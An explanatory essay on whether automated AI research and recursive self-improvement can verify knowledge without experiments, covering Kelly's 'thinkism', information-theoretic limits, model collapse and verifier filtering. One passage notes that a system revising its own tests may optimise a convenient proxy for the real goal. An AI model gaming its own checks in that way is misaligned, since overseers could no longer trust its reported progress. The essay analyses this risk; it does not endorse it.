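# Can automated AI research produce verified new knowledge without experiments?

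## The claim, the objection and what each means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to make a better AI system, which then does the same job more effectively. Automated research is research in which AI systems choose the work, carry it out and write it up with little human help. The two are linked because a system that could do all of AI research could design its own successor. In several forecasts, automated research then extends to the rest of science, and a large population of AI researchers running in a data centre produces decades' worth of new knowledge in a few years. An old objection is that such researchers would have no contact with the world they were theorising about, so they could think up any number of new ideas but could not find out which were true.

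AI development is already partly automated. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says it has not reached that point. In a survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) adds that repeatedly optimising a system counts as recursive improvement only if the gains also make the system better at producing later gains. Wen finds evidence of this only in limited settings, and counts independent validation among the main constraints.

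### The claim

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

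Good's argument is about design, but he does not say how the machine would find out whether a new design was better than the old one, and a design is only a conjecture until it is tested. Elsewhere in the paper, he expected the first machine to be built through successive approximation by speculation, theory and experiment, and he wanted its network properly connected to inputs and outputs so that it could learn from experience. The explosion he described therefore did not depend on thought alone, though his short statement of it leaves out the testing.

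According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, the research effort that AI systems contribute is growing at least 25-fold a year, against about 4% for human researchers. Forethought calculates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take roughly a 600-fold rise in total research effort over that decade. This figure already allows for ideas getting harder to find and for the diminishing returns of adding researchers to a problem at once. In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the ten years after it matches human effort, so the supply of thinking would far exceed what the calculation requires.

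In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered the best-known image, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that does 50 to 100 years of biology in five to ten. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the phrase in January 2026 and said such AI might be one to two years away.

Both forecasts assume that AI will still need experiments. Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because it would run into physical limits. He describes AI as a virtual biologist that controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run. He doubts that it could do a century of biology in one year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and hardware designs a minimum number of times to learn what nobody can deduce. Forethought likewise expects drug development and particle physics to speed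 up less than mathematics. It argues that progress is an average over fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could make up for slower progress elsewhere. It adds that AI researchers could re-use existing data and put enormous amounts of thought into designing the few experiments they did run.

Forethought then raises the research effort required by a factor of ten to account for the drag from experiments and equipment. This allowance is a guess, and it assumes that extra thinking can substitute for missing experiments, which is exactly what the objection disputes.

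The strongest form of the claim, that a data centre with no laboratory would produce the flood of new knowledge, therefore goes further than either Amodei or Forethought does. It still deserves an answer, because both forecasts rely on AI researchers finding out a good deal before the experiments or between them.

### "Thinkism" and a reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made the classic statement of the objection in 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium. Kelly grants that people can probably build a smarter-than-human AI, perhaps well before 2045, but says "not much" would happen the next day. He rejects the belief that "intelligence alone can solve problems", which he calls thinkism.

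Kelly argues that nobody will discover how a cell ages by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Nor, he says, could an AI think over the records of past nuclear experiments and have working fusion within a day. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In his view, simulations do not remove the need for experiments, because someone still has to test the simulation against the thing it simulates.

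Kelly combines two complaints. One is that thinking does not produce data, so some questions stay open however hard anyone thinks. The other is about time. Cells and people age at their own pace, and experiments on them take days, months or years of what he calls calendar time. The complaint about time is fair, and it limits how fast knowledge can arrive, but it does not affect whether a given piece of knowledge needed an experiment. Kelly hopes that AI will speed science up significantly, but he rules out instant progress, such as the scenario he quotes in which a superintelligence orders proteins by email and has the beginnings of nanotechnology in days.

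The reply in Michael Anissimov's *Think Twice* (2013) also splits the question in two. Anissimov, a writer sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, asks how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments could run faster than people are used to.

His evidence on data is mostly historical. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows none flew until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody used them to discover cells until the seventeenth century. Amodei gives a more recent example. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Anissimov adds that a mind with the right equipment can manage with very little data. In one study, half the participants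 recognised a portrait of Napoleon from an image of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits.

These are good reasons to think that people could make new discoveries from what they already know. They are weaker reasons to think those discoveries can be verified without experiments. The Romans could have thought of the balloon, but they would have had to fly one to find out whether it worked. And 168 bits are enough to pick Napoleon out from the faces a person already knows, but that person first had to learn his face by looking at it.

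Anissimov proposes that an AI could choose better experiments and run them faster, more efficiently and in parallel. He cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once. This answers the complaint about calendar time fairly well. He partly concedes the complaint about data, accepting that physical experiments "will be needed to verify the performance of models". He and Kelly disagree much more about how many experiments science needs and how quickly they could be run than about whether it needs them.

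### The objection as an argument

Kelly made the objection informally in a blog post, so the version below states the assumptions it needs. A "check" here means any procedure that can reject a proposed claim, such as a proof checker, the rules of a game, a program run or a measurement.

1. A claim counts as verified only if someone or something has put it through a check that could have rejected it.
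2. If the claim is about the physical world, only observation can serve as that check.
3. No observations enter a loop that runs no experiments.
4. Therefore a loop that runs no experiments verifies nothing new about the physical world.

"New" means new to the public record, and not merely new to the machine. (There is also an information-theoretic form of the objection, which rests on a theorem that processing data adds no information about their source.)

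The steps follow from one another, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is hard to dispute. It sets a standard for verification, not truth, since an untested idea may still be correct. The premise matters more now because, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, generative models have made candidate ideas very easy to produce, and the bottleneck is now deciding which ones to keep. When human science is reliable, it is because a measurement or a failed replication can rule out a conjecture.

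Premise 2 needs a small qualification, because logic alone can reject a physical theory that contradicts itself. But only observation can show which of the consistent theories describes this world, so the qualified premise supports the argument as well as the original did.

Premise 3 wrongly equates having no experiments with having no observations. A data centre with an archive has observations, and a measurement from 1950 can rule out a theory that a machine proposes tomorrow. The conclusion follows only for a loop with no access to such records, or for claims that the records cannot test. Kelly's examples are mostly of the second kind. On ageing, he says that "we don't have enough proper data". He may well be right, but this is a claim about the data now available in one field, and a critic would have to argue it separately for every other field.

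Nothing in the argument so far concerns self-improvement. To conclude that recursive self-improvement must itself stall, the objector needs a further premise:

5. An AI system can reliably make a better AI system only by verifying new claims about the physical world.

Kelly does not assert this premise. He accepts that the machine may be smarter than people and denies only that results will follow at once. The premise holds for some kinds of improvement and fails for others. Much of what makes one AI system better than another is in its programs, such as a training run that finishes sooner or code that passes its tests, and a computer can check these by running them. The premise looks stronger for broader improvements. If "better" means better at curing disease, someone has to score the system using results from patients or their records.

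### What a loop can lack, and what a claim can be about

An experiment is an intervention in the physical world made to observe the result. An observation is any information received from the physical world, whether new or already on record. Most of astronomy is observation without experiment. A check is independent if its result does not depend on the judgement of the system that made the claim.

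People who say that an AI system is "cut off from reality" may mean that it lacks new experiments, observations or an independent check. A data centre that runs no new experiments may still hold a century of measurements. A program that proves theorems may never have received any observations, but its proofs can still be checked independently. A proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language) accepts or rejects each proof, whatever confidence the program assigned to it. A system could also have plenty of observations but no independent check, if it alone decides whether its theories fit them. This is the worst case for verification, because none of the system's claims are independently tested, whether they are about numbers or cells.

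How a claim can be verified also depends on what it is about. The claim that a certain compound slows ageing in mice is about the physical world, so verifying it requires observation. A proof is enough to verify a claim about a formal object, such as a number or a graph, without any experiment.

Claims about programs sit somewhat awkwardly between the two. What a program will output follows from its code and its input, so in principle one could deduce it. In practice the only way to find out is often to run the thing. A computer experiment is a run made for that purpose, for instance a training run whose outcome nobody knows beforehand. Zenil and colleagues give the example of factoring a large integer: the answer is implicit in the input from the start, and getting at it can still take a great deal of computation. This is a way of learning something without any new information from outside.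 (How long a program takes on a particular chip is, strictly speaking, an observation of a physical object, though one that a data centre can make of itself.)

The categories are easiest to confuse in simulations. A computer experiment can settle what a simulated cell does, which is a fact about a program, but the claim that a living cell does the same is about the physical world, and only measurements of cells can support it. Kelly is right about this, although the measurements may be old ones. Forethought counts on simulations to replace physical experiments in parts of biochemistry and materials science. They can do so to the extent that someone has already checked them against physical measurements, under conditions close enough to those being studied.

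### Loops that copy, loops with a judge and loops that build models

Zenil and colleagues sort self-improving systems by where their correction comes from. In what they call a closed distributional loop, the current model generates examples and its successor learns mainly to match them. At best, the successor copies its predecessor perfectly, so the loop provides no signal for improvement. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate almost all the candidates, but they are selected using a rule set, a test, a verifier or a measurement. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system builds an explicit hypothesis, such as a program or an equation, works out its consequences rather than simply replaying them from training data, and uses observation or formal checking to choose between rival hypotheses.

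These categories overlap, because a loop that seeks mechanisms also relies on an external check. It differs in what it submits to that check. An explicit mechanism makes predictions beyond the data that suggested it, so there is more to test. One can accept all this without taking a view on the paper's larger thesis about what kind of prediction language models are trained to make.

The distinction depends on grounding, meaning the correction of a system by anything other than its own current output. The share of human or real-world data in the training mix is a poor measure of grounding. A program that plays Go against itself generates essentially all its own games, but the rules still correct it by determining who won. A large body of real data may correct a model very little if it only repeats what the model has already absorbed.

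An AI system can work with hardly any human help and still be corrected all the time if it reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its conjectures to a verifier. Zenil and colleagues worry about the loop in which one family of models supplies the proposals, the training targets and the judgements, because a rising score may then show only that the models' outputs have become more consistent with each other. The term "closed loop" is best kept for that case. Engineers who automate laboratories also use it for robots that carry out the experiments a program selects, but those systems take in new measurements at every turn, so "laboratory loop" is a less misleading name for them.

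Their hardest case is a system that must improve the tests it is judged by. The rules of Go are fixed, but a system that is to get better across many fields will eventually have to revise its tests. The more of the testing it takes over, the less there is to stop it from optimising a convenient proxy for the real goal. The problem is worse with an unfamiliar physical process, because the researcher has to work out what to measure before any test is possible.

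### Four questions

Whether a particular piece of automated research has verified anything comes down to four questions.

1. What proposes the new claim?
2. What could have rejected it?
3. Where did that check come from?
4. What does passing it prove?

Asking where a check came from shows which past experiments an automated research loop may depend on. A file of measured protein structures, for example, holds the results of decades of laboratory work, even if the system that reads it runs no experiments. Asking what passing the check proves helps avoid mistaking a result about a program for a result about the world.

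One example is a test that Anthropic gives each of its new models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. It changes the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A rewrite fails if it isn't faster or doesn't pass a set of correctness checks. Anthropic fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance, so neither depends on Claude's opinion of its own work. A pass proves that the new code satisfies the same checks in less time. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude made these gains without a laboratory. The test covers one small piece of code that had a lot of room for improvement at the start, and Anthropic warns against reading the results as speedups of real training runs.

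## The argument that a closed system cannot gain information

Kelly's objection is about particular sciences and the data they lack. A mathematical version would apply to every subject. According to this version, a closed system never contains more information than it started with, however long it computes, so an AI shut in a data centre could neither make itself more intelligent nor learn anything new.

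Researchers doubted unlimited self-improvement long before anyone tried to prove it impossible. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recounts how learning programs repeatedly improved for a while and then stopped, until many in the field called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall points out that they were mostly generalising from these failures. A theorem would be stronger, because it would cover programs that nobody has written yet. Critics have appealed to two theorems, one about complexity and one about mutual information. Both are correct, but people have drawn conclusions from them that do not follow.

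### The complexity of a closed system

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits.

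Suppose that a system is closed and deterministic: nothing enters it, it makes no random choices, and each state fixes the next. As *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) sets out, the rule, the starting state and the elapsed time are then enough to compute the state at any moment. This gives a recipe for a short program. Store the rule and the starting state, store the number of steps t, and run the rule t times. The shortest program that prints the state cannot be longer than this one, so

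K(state at time t) ≤ K(rule and starting state) + K(t) + c,

where c is the fixed cost of the instruction to run the rule. Stating t takes about log₂ t bits, plus a little to mark where the number ends. A billion steps can therefore add only about 30 bits, and doubling the running time adds one more.

*Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018) gives the same limit for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The limit applies to the whole grid. An observer who sees only a small part of it sees patterns emerge and collide, as if new information were arriving from outside. A part can be more complex than the whole, because a description of the part must also specify where to find it.

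In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), Yampolskiy applies this kind of result to AI. He reports a proof by Mahoney that the nth program in a chain of self-improving programs has a Kolmogorov complexity of order log n. For example, one can specify the thousandth program by giving the original program and the number 1,000, and that number takes only about ten bits. Yampolskiy concludes that such a chain could gain very little knowledge in practice, which follows only if Kolmogorov complexity measures knowledge.

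### Why complexity does not measure ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, accepted the theorem but rejected the inference in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete and prints out the winner. The winner might be extraordinarily intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than that of the program, since running the program is one way to produce it. Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random noise, so a few million random changes to the organisms' biology would raise it enormously, but would very probably make them worse at competing.

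The argument gains some plausibility from a theorem about the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will ever stop. A program that solves the problem for every program up to a certain size must itself be at least roughly that complex. Yudkowsky replies that high complexity is necessary for solving the problem but not sufficient, so a program that becomes more complex by taking in sensory data may be no better at solving problems.

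Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves, develops science and spreads between galaxies. By the mathematical definition of information, the entire civilisation and everything it has ever learned contain 400 bits. Specifying a single human brain takes far more, yet most people would expect the civilisation to be better at mathematics. The theorems do rule out some things, but these are remote from practice. For instance, Yudkowsky agrees that a mind without senses could not find the Busy Beaver number for 100-state machines, the largest number of steps any such machine can take before it halts, but he doubts that looking at the world would help much either.

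This is a good reply to the claim that a closed system cannot become more capable, although it relies on unlimited memory and time, which no data centre has. It is a weaker reply to the claim that a closed system cannot learn about the world. The scientists in the simulated universe learn the physics of their own universe, and their experiments are not evidence about cells or particles in ours. Similarly, Yudkowsky says that looking at the stars teaches an observer little mathematics but helps show where in the universe the observer is.

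The dispute started again when a Twitter user called Anton (@atroyn) used Kolmogorov complexity to argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes and answers the argument. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from available information. Anton reasons that a more intelligent program must express more of the world's complexity and so must be more complex itself. But no program can print another that exceeds it in complexity by more than a constant, so Anton concludes that no program can print a more intelligent one.

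The post rejects the inference that a more intelligent system must be more complex. A nearly ideal reasoner can be a short program, because a good rule for learning from evidence takes few bits to state. A bad reasoner can be very complex, because specifying it means listing all its peculiar mistakes. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them. The second uses the equation of a parabola and is both shorter and more accurate.

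Other commenters looked for an interpretation of Anton's claim that would make it true. If the original program is the shortest one that predicts as well as it does, any better predictor must be at least as long, and the original cannot print one much more complex than itself. This is true, but an AI that people wrote is very unlikely to be the shortest program for its level of performance, so it would have plenty of room to improve.

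Anton's argument also leaves out running time. A program that makes the same predictions in a minute instead of a year is more useful, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure speed, so the improvement doesn't count as a gain. Claude's 52-fold speedup of a training program is an improvement of this kind.

### Information about something outside

The data-processing inequality comes closer to Kelly's complaint because it concerns information about something outside the system. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a choice among n equally likely possibilities has log₂ n bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between M and D, written I(M;D), is the average amount by which learning D reduces the uncertainty about M. It is zero if M and D are independent and equals the whole uncertainty about M if D reveals M exactly.

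Let M be an unknown mechanism in the world, D the data that an AI has about it, and Y whatever the AI concludes. If M leads to D and D leads to Y, with no other route from M to Y, then

I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D).

The limit holds because the AI computes its conclusion from the data, perhaps with some random numbers unrelated to M. The data and the conclusion together therefore carry no more information about M than the data alone, and the conclusion by itself cannot carry more than the two together. Zenil and colleagues also include background knowledge B, which raises the limit to I(M;D,B). For a language model, B includes whatever it learned from its training text.

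A closed system cannot get past this limit by becoming more intelligent. If someone in another town draws a card from a shuffled pack and tells nobody, an AI has a one in 52 chance of naming it, and so does any successor it designs. The same limit applies to a language model trained on its own output.

The theorem does not rule out learning by calculation, however. The trillionth digit of π has only one possible value, so it has no uncertainty in the theory's sense, yet anyone who wants to know it must still calculate it. The inequality caps what a conclusion can reveal about M, but it does not determine how far below the cap a particular reasoner is, so it does not limit skill either.

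Zenil and colleagues illustrate the gap with a search. A file has n positions, exactly one of which contains a mark, and M is the position of the mark. All positions are equally likely. The complete file identifies M, so the ceiling is log₂ n bits. Now let a program inspect only b of the positions. With probability b/n it finds the mark and has no uncertainty left. Otherwise the mark is equally likely to be in any of the n − b positions that remain, which leaves log₂(n − b) bits of uncertainty. On average, then, the program has gained

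log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits.

With 1,024 positions, of which the program has inspected 512, this comes to 10 − ½ × 9 = 5.5 bits. This figure is an average. Half the time the program finds the mark and gains all 10 bits, and half the time it rules out half of the file and gains 1 bit. After 768 inspections the average is 8 bits, though the stored data and the ceiling are unchanged. Zenil and colleagues use the term "accessible information" for the most that any procedure can extract within a given computing budget. This amount can rise as the budget grows but never passes the ceiling.

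A variant of the example avoids the objection that inspecting more positions is just making more observations, in a file instead of a laboratory. In this variant, the file contains a logical formula in ten yes-or-no variables, and exactly one of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers makes the formula true. The program can read the whole formula at the start. If it then tries the combinations one by one, it gains the same 5.5 bits on average from the first 512 trials, purely by calculation.

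### How deduction can be informative

Philosophers have long found it puzzling that calculation can be informative. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, trace the puzzle to the standard account of information, which defines a statement's content as the set of possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid deduction rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out, so on this account deduction never adds information, and all of mathematics is contained in its axioms. In 1973 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction", because people clearly do learn new things, in some sense, from logic and mathematics. Carl Hempel had earlier answered that a theorem may be psychologically new to people who had not noticed that the axioms imply it, but is not objectively new.

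In Hintikka's account, deduction can increase "surface information" but never "depth information". He still counted deductions that use only "and", "or" and "not" as uninformative, because a truth table settles them mechanically. D'Agostino and Floridi object that a mechanical method may be unusable in practice. Each added variable doubles the length of a truth table, so a table with 300 variables would have about 10⁹⁰ rows. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method exists for the general case.

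D'Agostino and Floridi measure how informative a deduction is by what a reasoner has to suppose along the way. Take the premises "if A then C" and "if not A then C". C follows, but to show this a reasoner supposes A, then supposes not A, and reaches C both times. The premises contain neither supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary additions "virtual information", and they regard a deduction as uninformative only if it needs none. The more deeply the suppositions in a proof have to be nested, the more computation the proof can take to find, and the more informative it is. This seems to explain better than Hempel's account why a proof can be new to everyone, not just to a reader who has forgotten the axioms.

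A similar idea about data comes from Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, who measure information for an observer with limited computing time T. Consider all the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that time, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. For the best program, |P| is the "epiplexity" of the data, the structure this observer can extract, and the other term is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that looks random to the observer.

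On this measure, a deterministic computation can create information. For example, a pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a string of a million bits. The string's ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits, since an observer with unlimited time could try every seed. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, an observer who can't try every seed will find the string as hard to predict as coin tosses, so its entropy for that observer is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity stays tiny because there is no pattern for that observer to learn.

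Some computations also produce structure. Finzi and colleagues compared three simple relatives of the Game of Life, in which each cell in a row of 64 updates 48 times based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which makes regular patterns. They made no progress on rule 30 because they could not distinguish its output from noise. On rule 54 they kept improving as they used more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither the size of a program nor its running time determines how much there is to learn from its output.

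Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure it measures will be useful for a given task. The proofs establish only that epiplexity can grow at least logarithmically with the length of the data, and the larger values are estimates from training neural networks.

### Two mechanisms that fit the same data

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells. They hid h of the starting cells from a model and trained it to predict the final row. The model's error fell to h bits, the uncertainty left by the hidden cells. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. More computation could not reduce the error further, because the visible cells contained no information about the hidden ones.

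In science, the missing information is often which of two things causes the other. Suppose a file records whether two genes, G and H, are active in each of a million cells. Both are active in 40% of the cells, neither in another 40%, only G in 10%, and only H in the last 10%. Two rival hypotheses predict exactly these percentages. One is that G is active in half of all cells and controls H, which matches it 80% of the time. The other swaps the roles of G and H.

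Let M now be the choice between these hypotheses. The recorded data are equally probable under both, so I(M;D) = 0. By the data-processing inequality, I(M;Y) is also zero for every conclusion Y that anyone could compute from the file. More cells of the same kind would not help, however many there were, and neither would more thought. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A preference for simpler explanations cannot decide between the hypotheses, since they are equally simple. Zenil and colleagues point out that even where such a preference does favour one hypothesis, it only changes how a reasoner ranks the candidates and adds no observations.

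A biologist could distinguish the two hypotheses by silencing G. H should then be active in only 20% of cells if G controls it, and in 50% if it does not. An old paper would provide the same evidence if another laboratory had silenced G for an unrelated reason, though finding the result and recognizing that it bears on the question can take a lot of computation.

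## A language model trained on its own output

In the purest kind of closed loop, each language model after the first trains only on text written by the model before it, with no filtering and no new data. By the data-processing inequality, no later model can carry more information about the world than the first one did. The inequality does not determine how fast the models get worse or how much outside help would prevent it.

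### The best successor is a copy

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Let Q be the first model's distribution and R the successor's. Training adjusts R to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of log₂ 1/R(x) over texts x that the first model writes. It splits into two parts:

E[log₂ 1/R(x)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q), the entropy of the first model, does not depend on R. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode Q's texts using R's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if R and Q are identical. The optimal R is therefore identical to Q, including Q's mistakes.

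Suppose the first model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 30%. An exact copy has a cross-entropy of 0.88 bits on this question. A successor that is right 90% of the time scores worse, at 1.10 bits, because it gives too little probability to the mistakes in its training text. If a successor became more accurate by accident, further training of this kind would pull it back toward 70%.

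### How variety disappears

In practice the successor sees only a finite number of examples, N, so it cannot copy Q exactly. One way to measure the variety of a model's output is the chance that two texts drawn independently will differ, which is 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of text i. Assume that the successor reproduces its examples perfectly, so that it gives each text a probability equal to that text's share of the N examples. The share equals pᵢ on average, but because it varies from sample to sample, its square averages pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. Summing over all the texts gives

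expected variety of the successor = (1 − 1/N) × variety of Q.

After t generations, the factor is (1 − 1/N)ᵗ. With 100 examples per generation, about 37% of the variety is left after 100 generations. With a million examples per generation, only about 0.01% is lost over the same period. The loss is certain, but it can be very slow when sampling is the only cause.

Rare texts disappear first. A text expected to appear once in a sample of N examples is missing about 37% of the time, and in this simple model it can never come back. (A real neural network gives some probability to texts it has not seen, so its losses are less clear-cut.) In the simple model, only one text eventually remains. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that each text's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. For the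 question above, 70% of runs would therefore end with a model that is always right, and 30% with one that is always wrong. Each model's answers would be completely consistent, but average accuracy across runs would still be 70%.

### A share from outside

Now let a fraction aₜ of each update come from the true distribution P, and the rest from the current model:

Qₜ₊₁ = aₜP + (1 − aₜ)Qₜ.

Zenil (2026) uses this model to study self-training in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. He defines the outside share broadly to include fresh data, simulator results, and outputs that have passed an external verifier.

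Each update multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by 1 − aₜ. After n updates, the fraction of the original gap that remains is

(1 − a₀)(1 − a₁) … (1 − aₙ₋₁).

With a constant share of 10%, about half a percent of the gap is left after 50 updates. The share can also shrink over time. If aₜ = 1/(t+2), successive updates multiply the gap by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. These factors cancel to give a product of 1/(n+1) after n updates, so 1% of the gap is left after 99 updates and the model converges to the truth. If aₜ = 1/(t+2)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product is (n+2)/(2(n+1)). This never falls below one half, so the model always keeps at least half of its original error.

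The outside share shrinks to zero in both schedules, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 0.65. If every share is below 1, the gap shrinks to zero exactly when the sum of the shares grows without limit.

According to Zenil, a model must degenerate if its outside share tends to zero. He shows that a model with enough capacity converges to the truth if the share never falls below some fixed minimum above zero. In the simple model above, this condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary, as the schedule 1/(t+2) shows.

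Sampling error helps explain the condition. Suppose that each update adds an independent random error with variance σ² to the model's estimate of some average. In a fully closed loop, the variance grows by σ² per update. Under the 1/(t+2) schedule it still grows by about σ²/3 per update, whereas a constant 10% share holds it at about 5.3σ². A share that falls toward zero is therefore enough only if the random errors shrink too, for instance because each generation uses a larger sample.

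Zenil argues that recursive self-improvement, as its advocates usually describe it, pushes the outside share towards zero because the system needs less and less human or environmental input. But he defines outside signal to include verifiers and simulators, so a system could keep its outside share high without people.

### Model collapse in experiments

Shumailov and colleagues first circulated their results in 2023, and their paper made "model collapse" a well-known term. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model then wrote a continuation for each block of the original text, and they trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for several generations.

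Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points when none of the original data was kept for training. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about church architecture, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition did not help and doubled the perplexity.

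These experiments discarded most or all of the old data at every step, which is not how text builds up on the web. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to them. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, had each model write a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next one either on the new stories alone or on everything so far. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data were real only in the sense that they came from outside the loop.)

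For the smallest model, with 9 million parameters, the loss on held-out stories started at 1.82. With replacement, it rose to 2.39 by the fourth model and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, it was 1.74 at the fourth. A fourth model trained on an equally large but wholly synthetic dataset reached 2.18, so the amount of text does not explain the difference. The small improvement under accumulation may come from the extra training steps that a larger dataset allows. When the models favoured their most likely words more strongly, the loss under replacement reached 9.85 by the tenth model, as one would expect if rare text disappears first.

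Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data that the previous one generated. If E is the error of the first model, then the error of the nth is

nE with replacement, and (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)E with accumulation.

The second expression never exceeds 1.65E, because the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the training set when they are added, so their noise has correspondingly less effect. The error stays bounded even though the original data shrink to 1/n of the training set. It also never drops below E, so keeping the old data limits how much worse later models get but doesn't make them better than the first.

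The disagreement about whether accumulation prevents collapse is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean an error that grows without limit, while Shumailov and colleagues use it to mean a loss of rare cases that can end in a distribution unlike the original. In an experiment with images of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error, but the later models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories, which is at least the beginning of collapse as Shumailov and colleagues define it.

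### Filtering with a verifier

Both groups trained models on unfiltered model output. Companies that use synthetic data usually discard the bad examples first, which changes what the next model learns to imitate.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much accuracy could be gained by selecting the best of a model's answers. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard linear algebra problem whose answers a computer can check, and had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the problems. But the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, slightly worse than when the model produced a single answer, so the model's own probabilities did not help to find the good answers.

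The verifier does not need to be perfect. Suppose that a fraction p of the answers are wrong, and that the verifier keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)φ > pψ, or equivalently

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier choosing between two options, trained on unlimited data, is always right below this threshold and always wrong above it. With a verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, training can tolerate up to 75% wrong answers, compared with 50% without a filter. In practice the verifier also has to suit the generator. When they filtered news summaries written by the language model Llama-2, the stronger Llama-3 was a worse selector than Llama-2 itself.

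Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied filtering over many rounds of retraining in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They started with an image generator trained on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Without the filter, the digits degraded severely.

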